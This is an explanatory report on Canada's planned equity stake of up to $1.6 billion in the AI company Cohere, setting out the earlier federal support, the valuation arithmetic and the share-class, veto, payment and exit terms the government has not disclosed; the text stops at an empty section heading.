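# The dispute over the undisclosed terms of Canada's investment in Cohere

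## Cohere, the federal investment and who is involved

Cohere is a Toronto company that builds artificial intelligence for businesses and governments. On 29 October 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the federal government would invest up to $1.6 billion in it in return for part ownership (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$). The government published the sum and a list of the company's promises but not the contract, so Canadians do not know how much of Cohere they are buying, what say they will have in it, or what happens if it breaks its promises. Two Conservative members of Parliament, Leslyn Lewis and Adam Chambers, asked for those terms within days, and Chambers also asked why a company that was attracting billions from private investors needed public money. Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, defend the deal as a way to keep an important technology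 in Canada and give taxpayers a share in the company's growth. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that the state-owned corporation that negotiated the deal had declined to disclose what the government agreed to.

### What Cohere sells

Cohere started in 2019. According to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*, its founders are Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former computer science students at the university. Gomez, now the chief executive, had already co-written "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on.

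A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to read and write. Cohere lists several on its website. Command generates text, Embed turns passages into numbers so that a computer can compare them by meaning, and Rerank sorts search results so the most useful come first. North is a platform built on these models, with assistants and "agents" (programs that carry out a task in several steps) that work with a company's internal information. If an employee asks about an old supply contract, for example, Cohere's products can find the right files and draft an answer from them.

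Many companies sell similar products, but Cohere differs mostly in where its software runs. Someone who uses ChatGPT sends text to computers that OpenAI controls, but Cohere will install its models on a customer's own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud service, so that a bank or a ministry can keep its files inside systems it controls. These private installations bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue, according to *Cohere*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that tracks private companies for investors.

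Cohere markets itself as a provider of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) places the company within a wider effort by countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan to build alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The meaning of "sovereign" is somewhat unclear here, because Cohere is not purely a Canadian project. In April 2026 it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and said the combined company would be "anchored in" both countries, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). Carney says Cohere will stay Canadian under the agreement.

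### How large it is

Cohere is a private company, so the available financial figures come from its own statements, a leaked memo and outside estimates. The usual measure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force at a given moment. Cohere told its investors that its ARR had reached US$240 million in 2025, against a target of US$200 million, according to a memo obtained by the broadcaster CNBC and cited in BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

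The latest figure comes from Dina (2026), *‘Frontier fatalism’*, which reported Cohere's statement that recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* estimated that revenue at US$150 million for October 2025. Growth of 165% from there gives roughly US$400 million, but this is a rough calculation and could easily be off by a fair amount.

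Cohere also says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That would mean it had about 15 in the autumn of 2025, which seems very few for a company with that much revenue, so the count presumably covers only contracts of a certain kind or size. The customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu and two of Canada's largest banks, RBC and TD.

Cohere is small next to the leading developers. At the end of 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacra put OpenAI's annualised revenue at US$13 billion and Anthropic's at US$5 billion in July 2025, when Cohere had between US$100 million and US$150 million. Together the two larger firms had 120 to 180 times Cohere's revenue. Cohere has grown very fast but has fallen further behind. A year later the two firms' combined figure had reached US$100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped.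 Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), which is roughly 250 times Cohere's.

Cohere is also not trying to match these companies in everything they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all pursuing their own chips, but Gomez has ruled that out for Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*). Cohere is betting that many organisations will accept a somewhat weaker model if they can keep it under their own control. They may no longer accept that trade-off as the gap in resources widens. This is probably the largest commercial risk in the investment, and the government shares it.

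### What an equity stake is

Governments can put money into a company in several ways, and Ottawa has used most of them.

A grant pays for an activity the government wants, and the company keeps the money if it does what it agreed to do. Canada groups grants with "contributions", which can come with more conditions and sometimes must be repaid. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, an entry in the public register, lists an earlier $240 million federal agreement with Cohere under that joint heading. A borrower must repay a loan with interest, on a schedule, however well or badly it does. Under a purchase contract, the government pays for a product and receives it.

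An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership, and the company never has to repay the money invested. The government gets money back only if Cohere pays dividends or someone buys the government's shares. The price of those shares depends on what Cohere is worth at the time, so the stake may be worth nothing if the company fails. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes the upside, that Canada "will share in the company's success", and calls the deal a commercial investment.

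The choice of equity also explains why this dispute is about terms. A loan's size, interest rate and due date are most of what matters about it, but the size of an equity investment reveals much less. Two investors can each put in $1.6 billion and get different ownership stakes, voting rights and priority for being paid if the company is sold for a low price.

### Financing rounds and valuations

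Young companies usually sell new shares in batches called financing rounds, which are labelled by letter. Cohere's Series A raised US$40 million in 2021 and its Series B US$125 million in 2022. The government is joining its Series E, which has a target of $7 billion. The previous round raised US$600 million, according to McIntyre (2026) in *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake*.

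Schwarz Group, a German retail company that was already a major investor in Aleph Alpha, leads the round. The lead investor typically does most of the bargaining over price. Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. On 29 October, Cohere (2026) announced an "initial close", which means that some investors had committed while the company went on looking for more. Cohere declined to say how much of the $7 billion it had secured, though its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

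A valuation is the price that the parties agree to put on the whole company, and it decides how much of the company a given sum will buy. The *pre-money* valuation is the figure before the new investment goes in. The *post-money* valuation adds the new money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

investor's share = sum invested ÷ post-money valuation

News reports gave two valuations of Cohere that look inconsistent because one excludes the new investment and the other includes it. Bloomberg's figure, as Dina relayed it, was US$20.5 billion before the new money, with up to US$5 billion to come. The total of US$25.5 billion is close to the $35.7 billion that Cohere announced, at the exchange rate of the time. The $35.7 billion is therefore the post-money valuation, and it assumes that Cohere raises the full $7 billion. The pre-money valuation is about $28.7 billion in Canadian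 dollars.

At those values, the new investors would together own just under 20% of Cohere. Ottawa would own about 4.5% if it invests the full $1.6 billion at the same price per share as everyone else. This is inferred from the public numbers, and the government has not confirmed it.

Cohere was worth US$7 billion in 2025, and its value before the new money has roughly tripled in a year, but revenue grew almost as quickly. Sacra calculated that investors in 2025 were paying about 47 times annual recurring revenue. On the rough US$400 million estimate above, the multiple is now a little over 50, so investors are not paying much more relative to revenue than they were in 2025. Cohere would still have to grow a lot to justify that multiple.

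### The corporation that negotiated the deal

Canada Development Investment Corporation, or CDEV, negotiated with Cohere for the government. It is a Crown corporation, a company wholly owned by the Canadian state but run at some distance from ministers by its own board and managers. Dwight Ball, a former premier of Newfoundland and Labrador, chairs the board, and Elizabeth Wademan, who came from investment banking at BMO Capital Markets, is chief executive. CDEV reports to Parliament through the minister of finance, according to its *Financial and commercial expertise for lasting prosperity*, and oversees $75 billion in government assets across eight companies.

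The best known of those is Trans Mountain, which operates the oil pipeline to the Pacific coast. The rest of the list in CDEV's *Moving Canada's national interests forward* consists of a share in the Hibernia offshore oil project, an emergency lender to large companies, a $15 billion fund for cutting emissions, a $2.14 billion loan to the satellite operator Telesat, and a shell company that pays for the clean-up of an old uranium mine.

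CDEV has handled shares in private business before. The timeline in CDEV's *Creating value for Canadians* includes the sale of the government's Chrysler shares to Fiat in 2011, its final exit from General Motors in 2015 and its exit from Air Canada in 2024, which brought in $544 million. These are imperfect precedents for Cohere. The government acquired its stakes in the carmakers and the airline while those companies were in serious trouble, so it did not have to argue that a thriving business needed its help. General Motors and Air Canada were also publicly traded by the time the government sold, so anyone could look up what the public's holding was worth, which is not possible with Cohere.

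### The people and the parties

Carney leads the Liberal government and announced the investment himself. Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, has since been its main public defender. A member of Parliament would naturally ask Solomon about AI policy, but François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, is formally accountable for CDEV, the corporation that negotiated the contract.

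On the Conservative side, Lewis is the critic for AI and digital government, the party's spokesperson opposite Solomon. Chambers represents Simcoe North, in Ontario. He has called the deal good news for Cohere but is withholding judgment on whether it is good for taxpayers until he sees the details.

How far the two can press the matter depends partly on who holds a majority on House of Commons committees, which can demand documents. The parties divide committee seats roughly in line with their strength in the House. Government members can vote down a motion to produce the Cohere contract if they hold a majority on the committee; otherwise, the opposition parties can pass it by voting together.

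A majority in the House takes 172 of its 343 seats. The general election of April 2025 gave the Liberals 169, the Conservatives 144, the Bloc Québécois 22, the New Democrats 7 and the Greens 1. Two Conservatives crossed to the Liberals before the end of that year, leaving the government one seat short of a majority. One by-election or one more defection can therefore change who wins a vote, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to the make-up of committees in late 2026.

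## Federal support for Cohere before the investment, 2024 to September 2026

The federal government supported Cohere for almost two years before agreeing to buy shares in it. The government awarded the company a large contribution, signed a cooperation agreement with it and bought its software, and a federal bank took a stake in it. The public could learn a fair amount about some of these arrangements but very little about others, depending mostly on whether the government had entered them in a public register.

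### The $240 million contribution

On 6 December 2024 Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, announced up to $240 million for Cohere. This was the first award under a $2 billion plan, launched the day before, to give Canadian researchers and companies more of the computing power needed to train and run AI models. According to the Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the money would help Cohere raise enough private capital to persuade its "strategic partners" to build a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada. The department did not name the partners, but The Logic, a business news site, reported the same day that CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power, would build the data centre.

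The Government of Canada (2025) announced the final agreement on 20 March 2025, a few days after Carney became prime minister. It put the cost of the whole project at $725 million, about a third of which federal money would cover. The government again did not mention CoreWeave in its announcement, but Cohere confirmed the partnership to reporters, as BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre* reported.

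The public register gives more detail than either announcement about the form of the funding. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, the federal industry department) lists it as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", meaning Cohere must pay back some of it under certain conditions. The agreement runs until 30 April 2049, presumably to leave time for repayments. The entry does not state the conditions or how much is repayable, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $240 million was in effect a loan rather than a gift.

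Ministers called this money an "investment", the word they later used for the share purchase. But a contribution gives the government no ownership, so taxpayers did not benefit directly when Cohere's valuation rose from US$5.5 billion in early 2025 to more than US$20 billion in late 2026. This is a reasonable argument for buying shares instead.

*Strategic Response Fund*, a public notice on the project from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes a facility in Cambridge, Ontario, "built and operated by CoreWeave". Cohere is its anchor tenant, the large customer whose commitment justifies building it. The federal money helps Cohere pay for computing there. It may also pay for an "annotator workforce", people who label and grade the text that models learn from, since the title of the register entry includes one. The register does not break down the sum.

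Some Canadian data-centre operators objected that the government was helping to finance a project for an American rival, CoreWeave. In *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, Hemmadi (2025) reported a senior official's explanation, given anonymously, that Cohere had been training its models outside Canada because it could not get the necessary computing power at home, and that the government wanted to bring some of that work to Canada. The official said that Cohere had chosen the operator itself, and that no other Canadian AI firm was large enough on its own to justify a cloud company building a new facility. Frosst, the Cohere co-founder, said the company had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process.

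The official also expected the deal to be a one-off and thought later awards would probably go to projects where Canadian firms supplied the computing power.

### A customer and a "champion"

Solomon became AI minister in May 2025. That August, he and Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The memorandum's purpose, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), was to explore the use of AI across the public service and build up Canada's ability to use and export the technology.

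*Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Ottawa made no financial commitment in the memorandum. Some agencies were already using Cohere's products. ISED had built one of the company's models into a tool that summarises parliamentary committee meetings, and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had hired Cohere for work it would not describe.

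In late September 2025 Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, closed an AI conference in Montréal by promising, "We will build Cohere and we will make it a Canadian champion." Soltys (2025) reported that Joly justified this by the country's need for economic growth. Soltys also observed that governments are generally bad at picking winners. According to The Logic, Solomon helped bring about Cohere's deal with the telecommunications company Bell.

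The same conference opened with news that the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federal Crown corporation that finances Canadian businesses, had joined Cohere's latest financing round, as BetaKit's *Cohere’s valuation hits $7 billion USD following $100-million round extension* (2025) reported. BDC and another new investor, Nexxus Capital Management, together put in US$100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). BDC's portfolio page lists the year of the investment and the fund that made it, but not the amount.

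Two more Crown corporations, Export Development Canada and PSP Investments, which manages federal employees' pensions, had already invested in Cohere. The federal government therefore had an indirect interest in Cohere's share price well before October 2026. None of these bodies needed a cabinet minister to announce its investment, and their stakes drew much less attention than the later one.

Riehl's *The feds are picking Canadian tech winners through MOUs* reported in October 2025 that leaders of Dominion Dynamics, a defence startup, said the government had "anointed" Cohere. They hoped for the same treatment. Normally, a department that wants software asks for proposals and compares them over several months. Dominion's founder, Eliot Pence, suggested that once a company has a memorandum, each new piece of work can look like a continuation of an existing relationship, and the department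 never makes that comparison. Solomon partly confirmed this when he said the memoranda were meant to "expedite" purchasing from companies the government considered strategically important.

Critics outside the industry also worried about depending on one supplier. Timothy Lethbridge, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Ottawa's *Canada partners with Cohere to explore AI in the public service*, warned that committing to a specific technology is risky when the field moves so quickly, and noted that many Canadian companies work in AI.

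The government has published two software contracts since the memorandum. The first, worth $339,000, was for a one-year licence from November 2025 to use a Cohere model in CANChat, the public service's internal chat assistant. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*, found the contract on the government's open data site. Civil servants using CANChat could still choose models from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

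The second contract gave up to 1,400 ISED employees access to North, Cohere's workplace platform. Neither side would disclose the price when *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported the contract in April. Award notice *PR22111* on CanadaBuys, the federal purchasing site, lists the price as $965,790 for twelve months, or about $690 per person if all 1,400 employees use North.

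ISED awarded that contract without competition, which fits Pence's theory. The official reason was "exclusive rights". Cohere does own North, so nobody else could sell ISED the same product, but that doesn't explain why ISED needed North in particular. There is no direct evidence that ISED awarded the contract because of the memorandum.

The two contracts total about $1.3 million, roughly 0.5 percent of the earlier contribution. Judging by published contracts, Ottawa was far more important to Cohere as a funder than as a customer before October 2026.

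### The committee exchange of February 2026

On 5 February 2026 Solomon appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying AI. Michael Cooper, a Conservative MP from Alberta, said that Cohere had handed "the same $240 million" to CoreWeave, and asked whether the government had known beforehand that the money was "going straight into the pockets of a U.S. headquartered company".

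Solomon replied that the government was very proud to have invested in Cohere and that only four countries had companies building large language models. Cooper repeated the question and asked for a yes or no. Solomon said the investment had gone to a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and intellectual property. Cooper then said the answer was evidently yes, and cited a December 2024 *Globe and Mail* article in which an ISED official said CoreWeave had been part of the process. Solomon gives no direct answer in the official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026).

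The evidence suggests the answer was yes. The Logic named CoreWeave on the day of the first announcement. Hemmadi reported that by the day of the second, the government had obtained assurances about when CoreWeave's facility would open. In its register entry, ISED listed attracting investment from "a Data Centre provider" as one purpose of the contribution. Solomon was not yet in politics when the government made the award, so a plain answer would probably have done him little harm.

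Cooper overstated his case too. Cohere was buying computing power from CoreWeave. He also said the money came with "no strings attached", but part of it is repayable. If some of the funding goes to annotators, CoreWeave does not receive all of it. Cooper could accurately have said that a federal subsidy helped a Canadian company become a large customer of an American one, and that the government knew this when it signed.

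His more useful question was why Ottawa had not required a Canadian operator. He named eStruxture, a Canadian company that he said had built and run 14 data centres. Solomon replied that it was not his job to tell chief executives how to build a business. He added that Cohere had "built a data centre here in Canada". In fact, CoreWeave built it, and according to ISED's notice, Cohere does not operate such facilities.

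A government that gives out contributions can reasonably leave business decisions to the recipient. That position is harder to maintain when the government is a shareholder, because shares usually come with votes and large investors often negotiate a veto over certain decisions. Much of the Conservatives' later questioning was about whether Ottawa obtained such rights in October 2026 and whether it means to use them.

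### From grants to shares

Carney's government published its national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Until then, Ottawa had mostly supported technology companies through grants, loans and money for venture capital firms, which choose startups to invest in. The strategy added a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that could "at times" take equity stakes itself (Scott, 2026, *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder*). The aim was to give growing AI companies the large sums they struggle to raise in Canada, so that fewer would leave.

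The strategy mentioned the Canada Strong Fund, a new state investment fund with an initial $25 billion. The Deep Dive's *Carney Government's National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund*, citing a source quoted in the *Globe and Mail*, said the Tech Growth Fund would make smaller investments and the Canada Strong Fund would back emerging "national champions". According to the law firm Torys (2026), the strategy also promised that government would be a "strategic anchor customer" for growing Canadian firms. Ottawa was therefore planning to buy from companies it might partly own, which in November raised questions about conflicts of interest.

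The technology industry had mixed feelings about the shift. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a think tank, told Scott that the plan made the government a venture capitalist when it should have been freeing private investors to do that work. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, objected to ministers making "discretionary calls" about which companies deserved a stake. He doubted that the prospect of a government shareholder would persuade anyone to grow a company in Canada, and wanted conditions that help all innovative firms. Both objections apply to the Cohere deal. Carbonneau's seems the stronger, and it also supports critics of the secrecy, because outsiders need to see the terms to judge ministers' case-by-case choices.

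Solomon gave a few more details on The BetaKit Podcast at the start of July. "There's often a lack of a lead investor, we could play that role," he said, as reported in *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds* (Cole, 2026). A lead investor's commitment often reassures other investors. Solomon also raised the possibility of combining debt with equity to protect taxpayers' money. A common way to do this is a loan that the lender can convert into shares to benefit if the company does well, while keeping a claim to repayment ahead of shareholders if it does badly. Solomon did not say which form he preferred, and the government was still discussing the structure.

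The Cohere deal differed from these plans in at least two ways. Ottawa did not lead the round. Its $1.6 billion commitment was also about three times the size of the whole Tech Growth Fund, as *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) pointed out. Readers of the June strategy could have predicted that Ottawa would buy shares in AI companies, and Cohere was the obvious candidate, but the fund's size gave little reason to expect such a large commitment to one company.

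### The merger with Aleph Alpha

While Ottawa was working out how to take an ownership stake in Cohere, the company was preparing to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. Cohere announced the plan in April 2026, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September, which still needs final approval from regulators. The combined company will use the name Cohere worldwide, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere promised to keep research centres and leadership roles in each country. Aleph Alpha's office in Heidelberg will become a research centre, and Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become Cohere's chief operating officer.

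In February Solomon defended public support for Cohere on the grounds that its headquarters and intellectual property were Canadian. Two months later the company announced merger plans that would give it a second headquarters in Germany, which complicated the government's case. The merger makes business sense because Cohere gains an established partner in Europe. But a "dual-headquartered" company can formally keep two head offices while its top executives and most important research gradually move to one of them.

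In a merger, the smaller company's shareholders normally receive shares in the combined one, so Schwarz Group could build up its holding through both Aleph Alpha and Cohere's Series E. A shareholder with enough votes can influence where a company keeps its headquarters, whatever the management has promised. Potter (2026) reported in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* that the investment came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian. The value of that promise depends on how the contract defines "Canadian" and what the government can do if Cohere breaks the promise.

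## The announcement of 29 October 2026: what was published and what was withheld

Carney announced the investment at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) quoted him as saying that Ottawa was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private companies. Before signing, a private investor putting in this much would know its ownership percentage, its rights and how it could exit the investment. CDEV presumably knows these terms, since it negotiated the contract, but the public learned only the maximum price and what Cohere had promised to do.

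### What the government and Cohere published

The news release from the Prime Minister of Canada gives the sum as up to $1.6 billion, which the government will pay in stages. As part of the deal, Cohere will:

- "create" 1,000 or more well-paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit, by the same year, a minimum of $1.7 billion to "additional" computing infrastructure in the country
- stay incorporated in Canada and maintain its headquarters there
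- put money into Canadian research partnerships and offer openings to students and new graduates
- "keep working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI

The government also promised "regular reporting" on Cohere's progress, including on jobs and investment, and said the reporting and the staged payments would hold the company accountable.

Cohere published the outline of the financing round, a Series E led by Schwarz Group with a target of $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion. Ottawa's maximum investment is about 23% of that target. According to Dina, Schwarz had earlier committed US$600 million (about $840 million). Unless Schwarz has since added to that, the Canadian government may be investing nearly twice as much as the lead investor. It's unclear whether CDEV accepted the terms that Schwarz negotiated or obtained a separate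 agreement covering the jobs and the headquarters, which other investors had little reason to ask for.

Cohere also intends to spend $4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). That figure may include the $1.7 billion of computing. The government did not list the $4 billion plan, so it is probably a business plan rather than an obligation to Ottawa.

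The company also wants to complete two acquisitions, launch a cybersecurity product and train a new generation of its most advanced model, according to *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 智东西. All of this will draw on the same pool of cash, so unless the contract restricts how Cohere uses the federal money, nobody will be able to tell which of these things taxpayers paid for.

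### Whether Ottawa had paid

On 29 October the government had committed the money, but there is no public sign that it had paid any. The Prime Minister's release announced a "commitment to making an equity investment" and called the investment "planned". Four days later McIntyre still described it as planned.

Some of the coverage was less precise about whether the government had already invested. Trinh's headline implied that taxpayers were already owners, and Scott wrote that the government had "cut the cheque". They may be partly right, because Cohere named Ottawa among the investors in its initial close, and investors usually sign their contracts and pay for at least some of their shares at a close. But neither the government nor Cohere gave a date or an amount for a first payment. A report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), described what Cohere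 had received from Canada and Nvidia as funding commitments.

Ottawa has influence over Cohere while it still holds some of the money, because it may be able to refuse the next payment. Once it has paid everything, it can rely only on its rights as a shareholder and any penalties in the contract. The words "up to" also leave open how little the government could invest, and therefore how little of the company it could own.

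### How much of Cohere the money buys

The government has not published the percentage it will own. Outsiders can estimate it, but the answer depends on whether the $35.7 billion valuation already includes the new money:

if it does (post-money): $1.6 billion ÷ $35.7 billion = about 4.5%

if it does not (pre-money): $1.6 billion ÷ ($35.7 billion + $7 billion) = about 3.7%

Cohere announced its target in the headline of its release, and posted the same day that it was "targeting up to CAD $7 billion at a CAD $35.7 billion valuation". That wording could describe the valuation before or after the new money. 财联社 reported that Chadwick confirmed the other published figure, US$20.5 billion, excludes the new money, and 智东西 reported that Cohere would reach the higher valuation if it met its fundraising target. CAD $35.7 billion is therefore the post-money figure, and 4.5% is the better estimate.

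This estimate could be too high or too low. If Cohere raised $5 billion instead of $7 billion, the post-money valuation would fall to $33.7 billion and $1.6 billion would buy a stake of about 4.7%. Chadwick said the first close included most of the target, so a large shortfall seems unlikely.

The price of the later instalments could make a bigger difference. Suppose Ottawa pays half now and half in two years, when Cohere has doubled in value. If the contract fixes today's price for both halves, the government still gets about 4.5%. If it pays the going price each time, the second $800 million buys only half as many shares, and its total stake is about 3.4%. A fixed price would benefit taxpayers if Cohere's value rises, but if the value falls, the government would have to overpay unless it could decline to buy. The government has said that it will pay in stages but has not said how the contract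 sets the price of each instalment.

Dilution would then reduce the percentage further. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the whole. If Cohere later sold new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, a 4.5% stake would become about 4%. The stake wouldn't necessarily lose value, since the company would also have the cash from the sale. Some investors negotiate a right to buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage steady. If Ottawa has that right, using it would cost more public money.

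The Series E valuation probably counts Aleph Alpha already, in which case the merger would not reduce the government's 4.5%, even though Aleph Alpha's owners will receive part of the combined company. Komo, a company directory and not an especially strong source, gives Cohere's own shareholders about 90% of the combined company and puts its expected value at about US$20 billion, very close to the pre-money figure that Chadwick confirmed.

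### The class of share

The government has not said which class of share it is buying. Share class is the main reason two investors who each own 4.5% of a company can receive very different amounts when someone buys it. Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares, which entitle them to a portion of what is left after everyone with a prior claim has been paid. Investors in startups usually buy preferred shares, which often carry a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set amount before ordinary shareholders get anything.

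In the simplest kind of preference, the set amount is what the investor originally paid. When the company is sold, the investor can take that amount or convert to ordinary shares and take a percentage of the sale, and will pick whichever is worth more.

Suppose that Ottawa has invested the full $1.6 billion and that a buyer later pays $10 billion for Cohere. An ordinary 4.5% holding would bring in about $450 million, a loss of well over $1 billion. With a simple liquidation preference, the government could recover the full $1.6 billion if the proceeds covered every claim of equal or higher rank, which they probably would. The Series E investors would have claims totalling $7 billion. Komo puts the equity that Cohere disclosed raising in earlier rounds at about US$1.54 billion, or roughly $2.2 billion. Even if all those earlier investors had the same kind of preference and ranked equally,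 the claims would total about $9.2 billion, leaving aside any debts.

智东西 put Cohere's value at about $9.8 billion in September 2025, about a year before the announcement. For a sale at $10 billion, the company's value would only have to fall from $35.7 billion back to roughly that level.

The table extends the illustration to other sale prices. The middle column assumes that nobody ranks ahead of ordinary shareholders. The last column assumes that all the Series E investors hold the same simple preference and rank ahead of everyone else. None of these assumptions comes from the actual contract.

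| Sale price | Government receives with ordinary shares | Government receives with a simple preference |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | about $220 million | about $1.1 billion |
| $10 billion | about $450 million | $1.6 billion |
| $35.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $70 billion | about $3.1 billion | about $3.1 billion |

If Cohere were sold for $5 billion, the Series E investors would not recover all they paid. They would share the proceeds, and Ottawa would get back about 71 cents of every dollar it invested. Above $35.7 billion, the liquidation preference would make no difference, because converting to ordinary shares would pay more. A liquidation preference therefore protects investors against a low sale price, and it matters most to those who bought at a high price.

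Taxpayers would be worst off if the other investors had this insurance and the government did not. Suppose everyone else in the Series E holds a simple preference and the government holds ordinary shares. In a $10 billion sale, the others would first take their $5.4 billion. The government would get about 5.3% of the remaining $4.6 billion, or roughly $240 million, even if no earlier investor had a preference. Other investors' claims can therefore matter to taxpayers as much as the government's own. Schwarz is a particular concern because Komo describes Schwarz's commitment as "structured financing", a loose term that can cover arrangements with more protection than ordinary share purchases.

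CDEV, whose chief executive is a former investment banker, probably received preferred shares, as private investors in the same round did. The phrase "commercial basis" also suggests that Ottawa bought on similar terms to the other investors. But in the $10 billion example, the difference between the two classes of share is more than $1 billion, which is a lot for taxpayers to take on trust. The government could settle the question by naming the class it bought.

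### Influence over the company

The government has not said whether it will have a seat on Cohere's board, where directors choose the chief executive and approve large decisions such as acquisitions. A seat would give Ottawa information and a vote. Some investors accept an observer instead, who attends meetings without voting. For taxpayers, either might mean earlier warning that Cohere was running short of cash or considering moving work abroad.

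A veto would matter more than a board seat, because the other directors can easily outvote one member. Investors often negotiate a list of actions that a company cannot take without their consent, such as selling the business, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs or moving the head office. Without such a list, the government would have little influence, because 4.5% of the votes is not enough to block much. Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to Trinh, who cites the data firm CB Insights.

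A government also has reasons not to want much control. A minister who can veto a business decision will have to answer for it and will face pressure to use the veto whenever Cohere closes an office. Private investors may pay less for shares in a company whose strategy needs political approval. Ottawa could reasonably have chosen to be a mostly passive shareholder with a veto over two or three things, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. Publishing the list of veto rights, without any prices, would show whether it did.

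### Payment stages and broken promises

The government has not published the conditions for each tranche, or instalment, of its investment. Investors commonly either pay on fixed dates regardless of the company's progress, which mainly spreads the cost, or pay only when the company reaches a milestone, such as a set number of jobs or a signed contract for computing. The government's claim that its approach will hold Cohere accountable suggests milestones, but the government has not said that it will withhold money if Cohere misses one.

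Cohere has until 2030 to create the jobs and commit the money for computing. If Ottawa pays its last instalment in 2027, it will have nothing left to withhold at the deadline. Milestones would work much better if the government held back a substantial part of the $1.6 billion until near the deadline, or if the contract set yearly targets. But Cohere needs cash early to train models and buy computing power, so it has reason to want faster payment.

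Remedies are what the government can do if Cohere breaks a promise after receiving the money. A contract might require the company to pay a penalty, issue extra shares to Ottawa or buy back the government's shares at a set price. It might also require only a meeting to discuss the problem. If it contains no remedy, Ottawa could still sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what it had lost, and the loss from 400 jobs not being created is hard to value.

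Even a strict remedy is less useful against a company that misses its hiring target because it is running out of money. Such a company is the least able to buy back $1.6 billion in shares, and forcing it to try could destroy the business the government wanted to protect. Penalties work better against a healthy company that chooses to hire elsewhere, which may be the more likely way for Cohere to break its hiring commitment.

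### Selling the stake

The government will make money from Cohere mainly by selling its shares, so it matters when and how it can sell them. Private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares. An investor may have to offer its shares to existing shareholders first, or get the board's approval. These restrictions needn't worry taxpayers if Cohere does well and lists on a stock exchange, but if it doesn't, their money could be tied up for many years.

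Two common rights apply when someone offers to buy the company. One lets small shareholders join a sale on the same terms as large ones, so that a founder or lead investor cannot sell at a good price without them. The other lets a majority force everyone else to sell. Ottawa could keep its stake if only the first right applied, but under the second it might have to sell its share of a "sovereign" AI company to a buyer it opposes, unless it has a veto.

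The Investment Canada Act gives Ottawa some protection outside the contract, because ministers can review foreign takeovers and block those that would harm national security. A foreign takeover is the most dramatic way Canada could lose Cohere, so the absence of a contractual veto over foreign buyers would be less serious than it first appears, though the Act would not help the government get a good price.

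When a company lists on a stock market, its preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares, which ends the liquidation preference. Large shareholders often agree not to sell for several months, and special vetoes frequently disappear. If the Canadian headquarters depends on such a veto, taxpayers would want to know whether it survives a listing.

### Who receives the progress reports

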